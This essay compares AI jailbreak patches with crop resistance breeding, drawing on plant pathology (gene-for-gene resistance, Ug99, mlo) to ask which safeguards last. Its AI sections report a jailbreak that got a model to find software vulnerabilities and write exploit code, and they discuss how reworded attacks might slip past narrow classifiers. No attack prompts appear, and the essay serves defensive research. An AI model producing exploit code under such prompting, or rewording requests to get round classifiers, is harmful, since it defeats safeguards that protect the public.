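# Narrow jailbreak patches and broad robustness: what crop resistance breeding can teach

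## What do crop resistance and jailbreak patches have in common?

Crop resistance breeding means selecting plant varieties that inherit some defence against disease. *Unveiling the underlying complexities in breeding for disease resistance in crop plants* (Pati, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1900, when a researcher named Orton grew cotton on soil infested with a wilt fungus and selected the lines that resisted it. Jailbreak patching began in the last few years. When someone finds an input that gets past an AI model's safeguards, the model's developer changes the safeguards so that the input stops working. Breeders and developers both face threats that adapt to their defences, and both can design a defence against one particular attack or against attacks in general.

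Plant breeders have a much longer record of how long their defences last than AI developers do. A defence's durability is how long it stays effective while in wide use, under conditions that favour the attacker. *Concepts in plant disease resistance* (Ribeiro do Vale et al., 2001) gives a range from zero years, for resistance that a pathogen overcomes before the breeding programme has finished, to more than 130 years, for grape rootstocks that resist the phylloxera aphid. If patches and resistance genes fail for similar reasons, the crop record may help to predict which patches will last.

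### Jailbreaks, safeguards and patches

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any layer that prevents misuse, whether inside the model or around it. The main safeguard inside the model is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines dangerous requests. The layers around the model include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also lists access controls and offline monitoring among its layers. A company can repair a classifier by replacing it, without changing the model, whereas new refusal training alters the same weights that produce everything else the model does.

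Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which are called false positives, and sometimes let dangerous ones through. Developers accept some false positives on purpose. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this band of probably harmless requests a safety margin.

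Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Outside testers, government bodies and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. The company nevertheless thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. (The breadth of a jailbreak, meaning how many forbidden tasks it unlocks, is a separate matter from the breadth of a defence, meaning how many different attacks it stops. The comparison with crops mostly concerns the breadth of defences.)

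Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so it regarded the finding as borderline. It still patched the reported behaviour by training a new classifier to target it, and access returned on July 1. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

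That 99% figure applies to one technique. If the classifier has learned to detect the search for vulnerabilities itself, it might also catch other routes to the same result, but if it has learned the phrasing of the reported prompts, a reworded attack might get through. Either classifier would score 99% on the original technique, so an outsider could not tell them apart from that number. A narrow patch is a change that blocks a discovered attack and its close copies, while broad robustness is resistance that also holds against attacks the defender has not seen. Both are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output, which is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts were counted.

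Research on patching starts from similarly specific failures. *PatchBench* (2026) is a collection of jailbreak failures for testing repairs to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a request. It includes a failure only if the prompt was clearly harmful and the model gave usable help, rather than a vague or merely suggestive answer. Each item therefore gives researchers a specific behaviour to remove and a specific prompt around which to check whether the repair damaged the model's other behaviour.

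Researchers test whether a defence works beyond the attacks it was trained on by sorting attacks into families and leaving some out of training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. The harmful training examples came from three families: plain harmful requests, jailbreak templates written by people, and jailbreak text found by an optimisation algorithm. The defended model rejected 96.58% of attacks on average when trained on all three families, 96.44% when trained on plain requests alone, 98.32% with the human templates alone, and 97.18% with the optimised text alone. Training on a single family therefore lowered the average by at most 0.14 percentage points. An average can hide one weak family, and the researchers already knew all three families, but the result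 suggests that not every defence trained on known attacks is narrow.

### Resistance genes, races and matching pairs

Plant breeders distinguish two forms of resistance by how they look in the field. A major resistance gene, or R gene, is a single plant gene that stops the pathogen strains it recognises, often completely. Quantitative resistance is partial and usually comes from several or many genes of small effect. Fewer infections take hold, the lesions grow more slowly, and the pathogen produces fewer spores or takes longer to produce them. Major genes are convenient for breeders because a plant that carries one stands out in a trial, and there are many to choose from. Ribeiro do Vale and colleagues count between 20 and more than 50 known major genes for each of several crop-disease pairs, including wheat and its rusts.

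A major gene can fail because pathogens of the same species vary. In 1911 Barrus showed that samples of the fungus that causes bean anthracnose differed in which bean plants they could infect. Pathologists came to call such strains races, and they define a race by the major resistance genes it can overcome. To identify a strain's race, they expose varieties with different resistance genes to it and note which plants fall ill. They use "virulence" to mean a pathogen's ability to infect plants that carry a given major gene.

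The tomato gene *Ve1*, for example, stops race 1 of the soil fungus *Verticillium dahliae*, which carries the gene *Ave1*. Race 2 lacks *Ave1* and can infect plants that rely on *Ve1*, as *Genetics, Host Range, and Molecular and Pathogenic Characterization of Verticillium dahliae* explains. Growers planted a resistant variety, Pakmor, on a large scale, and race 2 quickly overcame it, according to *Functional Characterization of Verticillium dahliae Race 3-Specific Gene VdR3e in Virulence*.

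The general rule behind such cases came from research on flax. Harold Flor, a plant pathologist at the US Department of Agriculture, moved to Fargo, North Dakota, in 1931 to study the crop's diseases. Flax rust suited him because the fungus completes its sexual cycle on flax, so he could cross strains of the rust as well as varieties of the plant. Friesen, in *Introducing the H. H. Flor Distinguished Review in MPMI*, quotes Flor's 1971 conclusion that for each gene governing the plant's reaction, the parasite has a matching gene governing its ability to cause disease. Pathologists call this the gene-for-gene concept, and they call the parasite's gene in each pair an avirulence gene.

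Flor's evidence came from counting the offspring of rust crosses. Avirulence is usually dominant, so a rust strain can infect flax with one resistance gene only if both its copies of the matching avirulence gene are the recessive form. In the second generation of a cross between an avirulent and a virulent strain, a quarter of the offspring should meet that condition. If the flax has *n* resistance genes, the offspring must have two recessive copies of each of the *n* matching genes. If the rust inherits those genes independently, the expected share that can infect the plant is (1/4)^*n*, or one in 4 for one resistance gene, one in 16 for two, and one in 256 for four. Pati and colleagues report that the offspring did divide this way, with as many factors in the rust as resistance genes in the flax.

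With one gene on each side, there are four possible combinations of plant and pathogen. Disease fails to develop in only one of them, when the plant has the resistance gene and the pathogen has the matching avirulence gene, because only then does the plant recognise the pathogen. Ribeiro do Vale and colleagues state that there are no virulence genes and that virulence is simply the absence of avirulence. A race therefore overcomes a major gene by no longer showing the feature the plant recognised, without needing a new means of attack.

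James Vanderplank, a South African pathologist and potato breeder who then spelled his name van der Plank, turned these observations into a theory of breeding in 1963. He distinguished vertical resistance, which is complete, works against particular races and is controlled by a single gene, from horizontal resistance, which is incomplete, works against many races and is controlled by many genes. Coutinho, Drenth and Wingfield (2020), in *James E. Vanderplank*, credit him with shaping the whole field. They also report that later analyses placed vertical and horizontal resistance on a continuum, because many-gene resistance can include race-specific effects and a single major gene sometimes confers horizontal resistance. Critics also objected that no experiment can prove resistance to be horizontal, since a trial can include only the races available to the researcher and a new one may appear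 next season. Plant scientists now more often speak of race-specific and quantitative resistance.

The objection about proof largely applies to AI models too. Broad robustness is resistance to attacks the defender has not seen, but a test can only include attacks that someone already knows about.

### The correspondence

| Crops | AI models | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Model with its safeguards | The same defence in every copy |
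| Major resistance gene | Narrow patch | Stops the attacks that it recognises |
| Race | Jailbreak family | Attackers or attacks grouped by kind |
| Planted area | Number of users | Raises the reward for getting past the defence |
| Breakdown | Renewed attack success | The defence is still there but no longer works |

Uniformity and breakdown are two of the rows that fit well. Every plant in a field of one variety carries the same resistance genes, and every user of a model gets the same weights and classifiers, so an attack that works once will probably work elsewhere. *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection* (Michel, Löschenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes boom-and-bust cycles in which a variety goes from highly resistant to highly susceptible after a short period of cultivation. A jailbreak that restores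 a high attack success rate soon after a patch would be the same kind of event. Pathologists call a sudden loss of resistance "breakdown" and a gradual loss "erosion", and either could happen to a safeguard.

The pairing of race and jailbreak family is looser. A race is defined by the genes it overcomes, while researchers usually group jailbreaks by how they were made. A classifier may catch one jailbreak and miss another from the same family, and the *AttentionSwitch* results show that a defence trained on one family can stop others. The match between planted area and users is also imperfect, because every susceptible plant is food for the pathogen, whereas most users never attack the model. Still, a popular model attracts more people who want to break it and gives them more to gain.

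### Two hypotheses

The crop record suggests two hypotheses about safeguards:

1. A defence keyed to one recognisable feature of an attack fails when that feature changes.
2. A defence that acts on something all attacks need lasts longer.

The hypothesis about recognisable features generalises the gene-for-gene explanation. Applied to a patch, it predicts that the patch will usually stop the reported jailbreak and its close copies, but will be much less successful against attacks that reach the same forbidden output without the feature. It also predicts that how long the patch lasts will depend on how easily an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defence, can do without that feature. If removing the feature makes the attack fail, even a very specific defence might last.

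The hypothesis about shared needs is harder to draw from the crop evidence, because resistance can involve many genes without acting on something all attacks need. Resistance built from many small effects might last because it interferes with something every race must do to infect a plant, or because each change in the pathogen defeats only a small part of the defence and so gives it little advantage. Ribeiro do Vale and colleagues lean towards specific matching even here, reporting small race-specific effects in six of seven well-studied cases of many-gene resistance. For an AI developer, the shared-need explanation favours a safeguard aimed at whatever every successful jailbreak has in common, perhaps the harmful output itself, while the other explanation favours many partial safeguards, each of which may be quite specific.

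This analogy can suggest hypotheses about AI models but cannot prove them, especially because rust fungi mutate at random, while people who write jailbreaks can study a defence and plan around it. Testing the hypotheses requires attacks on actual models. If a patch trained on a single jailbreak still stopped unrelated ones after skilled attackers had worked against it for months, that would count against the hypothesis about recognisable features, regardless of how many resistance genes had failed in wheat.

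## Why does single-gene resistance break down?

Single-gene resistance usually breaks down because it depends on the plant detecting one molecule, and the pathogen can often lose or alter that molecule and still cause disease. Before a resistant variety fails, a mutation must produce a pathogen that the plant cannot detect, which may happen years before any farmer grows the variety. Growing the variety then makes this rare mutant common, because the variety stops the mutant's competitors.

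### How recognition fails

Plants lack the immunity that lets mammals learn from an infection, so each plant cell relies on inherited receptors. Pati and colleagues describe two layers of defence. In the first, receptors respond to molecules that many microbes share and switch on a general defence. Pathogens that have adapted to the plant secrete proteins called effectors, which suppress this general defence. In the second layer, receptors detect particular effectors, and many major resistance genes encode receptors of this kind.

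For a rust fungus on a resistant plant, resistance works and then fails in these steps:

1. The fungus secretes an effector into a plant cell.
2. The receptor that the major resistance gene encodes detects the effector.
3. The cell starts a strong defence and often dies, which stops the fungus from growing.
4. In another spore, a mutation in the avirulence gene alters the effector or prevents the fungus from making it.
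5. That spore lands on a plant with the same receptor. The receptor still works, but nothing triggers it in time, and the fungus reproduces.

An avirulence gene can therefore help the pathogen infect plants. It is called an avirulence gene because its effector sets off the defence in plants with the matching receptor. In the 1990s researchers cloned some of flax's rust resistance genes, and later identified matching genes in the rust. The rust genes encode secreted proteins that activate receptors inside the plant's cells, according to *The genome sequence and effector complement of the flax rust pathogen*.

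A pathogen can lose an effector in many ways. McDonald and Linde (2002) describe the bacterium that causes spot disease in tomatoes and peppers in *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance*. Some strains have lost a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome, that carried the avirulence gene. In others the gene no longer works, sometimes because mobile DNA has inserted itself into it. Resistance genes against this bacterium often failed within one growing season. Random changes are far more likely to disable a gene than to improve it, which helps explain how a pathogen can adapt so fast.

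Some receptors respond when an effector changes one of the plant's own proteins, rather than detecting the effector itself. In the weed thale cress, the receptor RPM1 responds to two unrelated bacterial effectors because both act on the same plant protein. RPM1 therefore detects more attacks than a receptor that recognises one effector's shape, although a bacterium that lost both effectors would presumably still escape.

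All this applies to pathogens such as rusts and mildews, which feed on living tissue and starve when the plant kills an infected cell. Other fungi kill plant cells and feed on the remains, so the same defence feeds them. With these fungi, Pati and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which plants that recognise the effector fall ill and plants without the receptor stay healthy.

### What Flor's crosses showed

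Flor developed the gene-for-gene concept from patterns of inheritance alone, decades before anyone could see a receptor or an effector. To keep those patterns easy to interpret, he identified pathogen races using 18 flax lines that each carried a single resistance gene.

A researcher crosses two strains of flax rust by infecting flax leaves with each strain and moving nectar, which contains the fungus's fertilising spores, from one strain's infections to the other's. In the second generation of Flor's crosses, about a quarter of the offspring could infect flax that had one matching resistance gene.

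We would expect that quarter if virulence came from losing the effector, because a strain with even one working copy of the avirulence gene still makes it. If virulence had instead come from gaining a new function, one copy would probably have been enough, and about three quarters of the second generation should have infected the plant.

In 1956 Flor reported a more direct test. He exposed rust to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations, and obtained mutants that could infect flax the original strain could not. A single mutation could therefore make an avirulent rust virulent, without any crossing.

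Flor's results were messier than the one-to-one pairing that textbooks often take from them. Pati and colleagues note that some races gave different reactions on flax lines where a simple pairing predicted the same reaction. Flor proposed that either several avirulence genes lay very close together on the chromosome, or different versions of one avirulence gene matched different resistance genes. In either case, a pathogen may be able to escape one resistance gene and still be detected by a closely related one, though the basic account of how resistance fails stays the same.

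### How quickly a mutant takes over

A mutation that disables one particular gene is rare, but pathogens are numerous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rust epidemic produces 10^12 spores and that the avirulence gene mutates in one spore in ten million, a rate of 10^-7. The expected number of mutants is

10^12 × 10^-7 = 10^5,

or about 100,000. McDonald and Linde use smaller numbers to make the same point: at a mutation rate of 10^-5, a population of a million should contain 10 mutants and a population of a hundred million should contain 1,000. Most mutant spores die without infecting anything, as most spores do, but with 100,000 of them it is likely that some will survive.

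This calculation assumes that one mutation is enough, which is true for a pathogen with a single copy of each gene, such as powdery mildew. The rust spores that blow from field to field carry two copies, and if both work, both have to fail. The expected number of spores in which both fail at once is 10^12 × 10^-14 = 0.01, or one such spore in every hundred epidemics of this size. But a strain that already has one defective copy needs only one more mutation. Flor found strains like this when he fertilised single races with themselves and got both avirulent and virulent offspring.

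Once a mutant exists, its spread depends on how much better it reproduces than its competitors. Its odds are the number of mutants divided by the number of non-mutants. If, for illustration, the odds start at one in a million and double each generation, they are 2^*t* × 10^-6 after *t* generations. The mutant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which takes log₂(10^6), or about 20 generations.

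For most of that time growers would notice nothing. After 10 generations the mutant makes up only 0.1% of the population, and a survey of a few hundred samples would probably miss it. It reaches 3% after 15 generations, 51% after 20 and 89% after 23. If the fungus completed six generations a year, the variety would look sound for more than two years and then fail within about a year and a half.

The mutant's starting frequency makes little difference. If it began at one in ten million, the mutant would need only three or four more generations to reach half the population. The share of the crop planted with the resistant variety matters much more. Suppose this share is *θ*, spores land at random, and the mutant reproduces as well as other strains on ordinary plants. Non-mutants can then reproduce only on the remaining 1 − *θ*, so the ratio of mutants to non-mutants grows by a factor of 1/(1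 − *θ*) each generation.

| Share of crop with the resistance gene | Growth in the mutant's odds per generation | Generations from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | about 131 |
| 50% | 2 times | about 20 |
| 90% | 10 times | about 6 |

These figures leave out any harm the mutation does to the pathogen. If losing the effector made the mutant reproduce 10% less on every plant, it would gain nothing where the variety covered 10% of the crop, but it would still increase ninefold each generation where the variety covered 90%. Such harm is one reason some single resistance genes have lasted.

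### Boom and bust

This effect of planted area drives the boom-and-bust cycle. A new variety with a major resistance gene stays healthy while neighbouring crops fall ill, so more farmers plant it. The larger area then speeds up the growth of any race that can infect the variety. The variety fails, farmers switch to one with a different gene, and the cycle can begin again. According to McDonald and Linde, the cycle is best documented in the rusts and powdery mildews of cereals. They add that the matching race can arise through local mutation or gene exchange between strains, or can arrive from elsewhere.

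Van den Berg, Lannou and colleagues (2014) write in *Quantitative resistance can lead to evolutionary changes in traits* that planting major resistance genes over large areas has in most cases made them fail quickly. A 1970 technical bulletin from the U.S. Department of Agriculture gives an example from oats. The mix of stem rust races in the United States was stable between 1923 and 1942, but over some 45 years of study the fungus adapted to one new oat variety after another, including varieties that combined several resistance genes.

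Late blight of potatoes shows that a pathogen may need little genetic variety to overcome resistance genes. The pathogen reached Europe in 1845, probably as a single clone from the United States, and caused the Irish famine. Only one of its two mating types had arrived, so it could not reproduce sexually, and nobody reported the other type in Europe until 1980. It still overcame major resistance genes that breeders had used in potatoes. McDonald and Linde estimate that these older, asexual populations took 4 to 6 years on average to cause detectable damage on varieties that had been resistant, and they give the same figure for the newer, sexual populations.

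They also give 4 to 6 years for powdery mildew of barley and wheat. In barley, most major genes against mildew lost their effect as races with the matching virulence spread, and many varieties with two such genes soon became susceptible too.

These averages probably understate how long major genes last, because McDonald and Linde left out genes that had stayed effective. They warn that the times varied widely between genes, and that the literature seldom contains accurate records of how long a gene took to fail.

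### *Sr31* and Ug99

The wheat gene *Sr31*, which protects against stem rust, stayed effective for much longer. It came from rye, on a chromosome arm that had become attached to a wheat chromosome. In China it helped to control the disease from the 1970s, according to *Seedling Resistance to Stem Rust and Molecular Marker Analysis of Resistance Genes*. Then in 1998 a new race, named Ug99, appeared in Uganda. *High-resolution mapping of SrTm4, a recessive resistance gene to wheat stem rust* identifies it as the first stem rust race to defeat *Sr31*.

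By then many of the world's wheat varieties depended on genes that Ug99 could overcome. *Identification and characterization of wheat stem rust resistance gene Sr21* reports that Ug99 could infect roughly 90% of varieties. Not all of those had relied on *Sr31*, since Ug99 could also overcome *Sr38* and other genes. Researchers in Kenya later tested more than 200,000 wheat samples, and *Identification of stem rust resistance genes in wheat cultivars in China* reports that only 5–15% of the wheat samples grown worldwide resisted the Ug99 group. Only two of the 118 Chinese varieties did. Norman Borlaug, a wheat breeder and Nobel Peace Prize winner, called for an international campaign against the rusts.

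Ug99 also kept changing. Within a few years, researchers found related races that could overcome *Sr24*, *Sr36* and other genes that breeders might have used to replace *Sr31*, so switching to one of those genes would have given breeders only a few more years of resistance. Researchers eventually recorded 13 variants in 13 countries.

Farmers in southern Ethiopia had a similar experience with a variety called Digalu, which resisted Ug99, the most feared group of races. That resistance did not protect the crop in 2013–2014, when TKTTF, a race outside that group, caused an epidemic there. *Evaluation and identification of stem rust resistance genes* estimates that Digalu probably covered 20,000 to 40,000 hectares at the time.

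*Identification of wheat stem rust resistance genes in wheat cultivars* describes a model in which the expected world loss to stem rust without durable resistance is 306 million tonnes of wheat, worth $54.7 billion at 2010 prices. That is only 1.3% of the total harvest of 23 billion tonnes, but the losses fall unevenly. In the 1916 epidemic, wheat yields dropped by 12.7 bushels per acre in North Dakota and 10.3 in South Dakota. That epidemic followed the spread of a single popular variety, Marquis, and not the failure of a known resistance gene, so it shows the danger of uniform planting more than of relying on one gene.

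### Which pathogens adapt fastest?

McDonald and Linde argue that how long a resistance gene remains effective depends largely on the pathogen population it is exposed to. Their best example is *Lr13*, a wheat gene for resistance to leaf rust. It failed within a few years in North America, South America, Europe and South Africa, but remained effective in Australia for more than 20 years. Australia had fewer races of the fungus than Canada, perhaps because only a few strains had ever reached Australia.

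They expect pathogens to adapt fastest when three conditions hold, apart from a high mutation rate:

- **Large populations.** A large population contains more mutants and loses fewer of them by chance. Harsh winters and crop rotation can kill most of a pathogen population and so slow its adaptation.
- **Sexual recombination.** Without it, a virulence mutation remains in the strain where it arose, even if that strain is weak. Sexual reproduction can move the mutation into stronger strains. The most dangerous pathogens in this scheme reproduce both ways, because sexual reproduction creates new combinations and asexual reproduction then copies the successful ones.
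- **Long-distance spread.** Wind can carry rust and mildew spores across a continent, whereas a soil fungus may stay in one field unless people move it.

Stem rust reproduces sexually on barberry bushes. *High-resolution mapping of SrTm4* credits removing barberry and planting resistant varieties with keeping the disease under control for decades.

To test the scheme, McDonald and Linde gave each pathogen 1 to 3 points for each of the three conditions and 1 or 2 points for mutation rate. They then compared the scores with how long resistance had lasted. Some of their cases fit well and others do not:

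| Disease | Spread | Reproduction | Population | Total score | Average years to breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powdery mildew of barley and wheat | High | Mixed | Large | 10 | 4–6 |
| Wheat stem rust, without barberry | High | Asexual | Medium | 7 | 4–6 |
| Bacterial spot of tomato and pepper | Low | Asexual | Large | 7 | 1–3 |
| Late blight, older populations | High | Asexual | Small | 6 | 4–6 |
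| Root-knot nematode of tomato | Low | Asexual | Medium | 5 | 1–3 |
| Fusarium wilt of tomato | Low | Asexual | Small | 4 | More than 15 |

Data from 34 combinations of crop and pathogen supported the scheme only weakly. The correlation with faster breakdown was 0.36 for mutation rate and 0.26 each for population size and spread, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Only the correlation for mutation rate was statistically significant at the usual threshold. For reproduction the correlation was −0.32, so pathogens with the kinds of reproduction that the scheme rated riskier tended, if anything, to take longer to overcome resistance. Adding the scores for mutation and spread gave a correlation of 0.35, which rose to 0.46 when McDonald and Linde removed the root-knot nematode. Their reason was that contaminated soil and machinery may spread the worm further than they had assumed, but dropping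 the worst-fitting case after seeing the result will improve almost any correlation.

The result for mutation is also less informative than it looks. Few pathogens have a measured mutation rate, so McDonald and Linde gave every bacterium 2 points and nearly every other pathogen 1. Their mutation score therefore mostly separates bacteria from the rest. The bacteria may also help explain the odd result for reproduction, because McDonald and Linde classed them all as asexual and some overcame resistance very quickly.

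Jailbreaks have rough counterparts to all three conditions: the number of attempts, the combining of known techniques, and the sharing of prompts that work. The crop data are too weak to rank the conditions, but they give developers reason to expect that the same patch, like *Lr13*, might last longer in some settings than in others, depending on how many people attack it and how freely they share results.

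Most plant viruses have RNA genomes and mutate at rates several orders of magnitude higher than microbes with DNA genomes, but this does not always make resistance break down quickly. García-Arenal and McDonald (2003), in *An Analysis of the Durability of Resistance to Plant Viruses*, examined 50 uses of resistance against 29 viruses and found that resistance lasted more often than not. In a third of the crop-virus combinations, nobody had reported a strain that could overcome it. In another third, such strains existed but had not become common, even though farmers were growing resistant varieties on much of the land.

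## What makes crop resistance last?

Roy Johnson, who studied wheat rusts at the Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge, defined durable resistance in *Durable Resistance* (1981) as resistance that remains effective while farmers widely grow a variety that has it. His definition is based on past performance, so a resistance can qualify regardless of how many genes produce it or what those genes do.

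Wide growing is the hardest part of the definition to meet. In a chapter of *Breeding Strategies for Resistance to the Rusts of Wheat* (CIMMYT, 1988), Johnson explained that trial plots, even in many places, cover far less land than commercial fields, so a rare mutant of the pathogen has few chances to infect the variety. A variety that relies on one new gene can therefore pass every trial. Johnson concluded that breeders can identify durable resistance only after farmers have grown the variety widely. In *Classical Plant Breeding for Durable Resistance to Diseases*, he added that durable resistance has no single genetic model and no typical appearance in the field.

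Past durability can also be a poor guide to future durability. Other contributors to the 1988 volume counted *Sr31* among the most effective single genes against stem rust in the world, and they knew of no race that could overcome it. About 60% of the wheat lines in one of CIMMYT's international trials carried the gene. Ug99, a race that could overcome it, appeared ten years later. To predict which resistances will last, breeders need to know why some do. The two main possible explanations are the number of genes involved and how much fitness a pathogen loses by evading them.

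### Why many small effects should last

The usual argument for quantitative resistance is that a pathogen gains little by overcoming a gene of small effect. The earlier calculation for a major gene can show how much difference this makes. Suppose a resistance gene cuts the pathogen's reproduction by a fraction *r* on plants that carry it, and those plants cover a share *θ* of the crop. A mutant that evades the gene reproduces normally everywhere, so its odds grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *θr*) each generation. If the gene covers 90% of the crop, the results are:

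| Cut in reproduction from one gene | Growth in the mutant's odds per generation | Generations from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times | about 6 |
| 50% | 1.82 times | about 23 |
| 20% | 1.22 times | about 70 |
| 5% | 1.05 times | about 300 |

A fungus with six generations a year takes 50 years to go through 300 generations. Even then, growers would have lost only that gene's 5%, and the variety's other genes would still work.

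When a resistance gene has a small effect, a small reduction in reproduction can also stop a mutant that evades it. If evading the gene reduces the mutant's reproduction by a fraction *c* on every plant, the growth factor becomes (1 − *c*)/(1 − *θr*), and the mutant spreads only if *c* is less than *θr*. For a gene with a 5% effect on 90% of the crop, a 4.5% reduction is enough to stop the mutant. For a gene that gives complete resistance on the same area, the reduction would have to be 90%.

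In this calculation, the size of each gene's effect determines how quickly the pathogen overcomes resistance. A variety with one weak gene would keep its resistance as long as a variety with twenty, but one such gene would give too little resistance to be worth much, so breeders need many of them to protect a crop.

Pilet-Nayel, Moury and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection*, list further reasons why quantitative resistance might last. The genes may act through different mechanisms or at different stages of infection, and they may push the pathogen's evolution in conflicting directions. The pathogen may also need several mutations to overcome all of them. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because each mutation gives the pathogen a slight advantage by itself, so the pathogen can accumulate them one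 at a time. Quantitative resistance should therefore erode gradually rather than break down as major-gene resistance does.

Researchers know less about what the genes behind quantitative resistance do. By 2017 they had cloned only about 15 of them. Some encode receptors much like those encoded by major genes, while others encode transporters, enzymes or defensive proteins. In potatoes, quantitative resistance to late blight comes mainly from thickened cell walls, which a pathogen cannot get through just by no longer making one protein.

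### The field record

One of the longest records comes from the UK's Recommended List, an annual guide for farmers that rates cereal varieties' resistance to each disease from 1 (very susceptible) to 9 (largely immune). *Achievements in breeding cereals with durable disease resistance in Northwest Europe* (James Brown, 2021) used these ratings to assess breeders' progress. In 1985, every fully recommended winter wheat was rated 3 or 4 for Septoria leaf blotch, the region's most costly wheat disease. On the 2021/22 list, 13 of 33 varieties were rated 7 or 8 and only two were rated 4. Breeders made nearly all of this progress by selecting for quantitative resistance in the field, without knowing which genes they were selecting.

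Rising ratings show that breeders improved new varieties, but not whether old varieties kept their resistance. Yellow rust of wheat gave a better test of that. Until 2010 the fungus in northwest Europe reproduced only asexually and had a limited range of races. In 2011 a far more diverse population that originated in eastern Asia infected crops across western Europe. It quickly overcame major resistance genes in the varieties Warrior and Torch. Many varieties with quantitative resistance stayed resistant, although breeders had selected them against the old population. Two of them, Crusoe and Revelation, remained strongly resistant through further large changes in the fungus in 2014 and 2016.

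This is close to broad robustness, because the resistance held against races the breeders had never seen. But it was not equally effective against all of them. Yellow rust generally became more severe on established varieties, but a few varieties became more resistant after one of the changes. Brown suggests that these varieties had moderately effective recognition genes, or that their quantitative resistance worked better against some races than others.

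Cappelle Desprez, an older wheat that was the UK's dominant variety in the early 1960s, kept a moderate resistance to yellow rust through almost 20 years of widespread use. Johnson tested whether this resistance was a leftover effect of race-specific genes that the fungus had already overcome. He took varieties with the same known race-specific component and compared the worst infection that any race caused on each in a 1980 trial. It was 4% on Maris Widgeon, 37% on Cappelle Desprez and 75% on Desprez 80. The known component could not explain such a wide range, so other genes had to be responsible.

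Researchers found some of those genes by studying plants with missing chromosomes. Yellow rust covered 12.6% of the top leaf on normal Cappelle Desprez plants and 48.8% on plants that lacked one particular chromosome. Plants with one copy of certain other chromosomes instead of two were more resistant than normal, which suggests that Cappelle Desprez also had genes that helped the fungus. The variety's resistance was the net result of these effects, and Johnson could not say which of them had made it last.

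Cowger and Brown reviewed the wider evidence in *Durability of Quantitative Resistance in Crops* (2019). They found that some quantitative resistance has eroded, especially where farmers planted it extensively and epidemics were regular, but that it has generally declined more slowly than major-gene resistance. They also concluded that pathogens adapt slowly to race-specific genes with minor or moderate effects. Breeders can keep up with that pace, and in practice they can treat such genes as durable for a decade or more. This fits the calculation above, in which a small effect protects a gene whether or not it is race-specific.

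### Single genes that have lasted

Resistance from a single gene can last, so durability may not depend mainly on the number of genes. Barley mildew is the most useful test case because breeders used two very different kinds of single gene against the same fungus in the same region. Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1980s, they introduced a new major gene into European varieties about once every three years. The fungus overcame all of these genes rapidly, in some cases within two years of the first variety's release. Farmers have relied on the other kind, *mlo*, since 1979. Brown estimates that it is now in at least half of spring barley varieties and covers at least half the area. Researchers have found strains of the fungus with minor adaptation to *mlo*, but it is still highly effective.

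*mlo* is an altered form of a normal barley gene, *Mlo*, whose protein the mildew fungus needs to enter the cells of the leaf surface. The altered form does not help the plant recognise pathogens. A barley plant with two altered copies resists mildew almost completely because it lacks what the fungus needs, but a single normal copy makes the plant susceptible again. Bread wheat has three *Mlo* genes, so researchers had to disable all three to give it the same resistance.

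Pathologists call *Mlo* a susceptibility gene, a plant gene that a pathogen exploits. *Genome Editing in Crop Plant Research* reports that resistance from major genes often lasts only one to five years. The difference in mechanism may explain why *mlo* resistance has lasted so much longer. A fungus can escape detection by a receptor by losing one protein, but to overcome *mlo* it would have to enter the cell without the help of the MLO protein, and losing a gene is unlikely to make that possible. This explanation is partly a guess, because nobody yet knows what MLO does for the plant.

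The fungus has been under strong selection to overcome *mlo*. With *mlo* in half the crop, a strain that fully evaded it and otherwise reproduced normally would double relative to other strains every generation. The resistance has held for four decades, which suggests that strains able to evade it hardly ever arise, or that evasion cuts their reproduction by at least half.

Wheat's *Lr34* is also a single gene, with only a partial effect. According to the CIMMYT volume, the use of *Lr34* together with *Lr13* goes back to the varieties Americano 44D (Uruguay, 1918) and Frontana (Brazil, 1934), and the pair controlled leaf rust in many later wheats. *Discovery of a Novel Leaf Rust (Puccinia recondita) Resistance Gene in Rye* lists *Lr13* among the race-specific genes that quickly lost their effect in Canada, so *Lr34* is probably the main reason the pair worked for so long.

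*Lr34* encodes a transporter, a protein that moves substances across cell membranes. It protects wheat against leaf rust, yellow rust and powdery mildew, although mildew is only distantly related to the rusts. A receptor for one rust effector would be unlikely to protect against all three. *Lr34* more probably makes the plant a poorer host for all three fungi, in which case no fungus could overcome the resistance by losing a single molecule. Another wheat gene, *Lr67*, encodes a sugar transporter and protects against the same three diseases and stem rust.

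It is hard to tell how much this mechanism has helped *Lr34* last, because the gene's effect is partial and would put only weak selection on the fungus anyway. The same is true of *Sr2*, a gene that gives adult wheat partial resistance to stem rust. When the CIMMYT volume came out, farmers in the northern Great Plains had grown varieties with *Sr2* and other genes on millions of hectares for nearly 30 years without serious disease. *mlo* is better evidence for the mechanism, because its effect is almost complete and it has still lasted.

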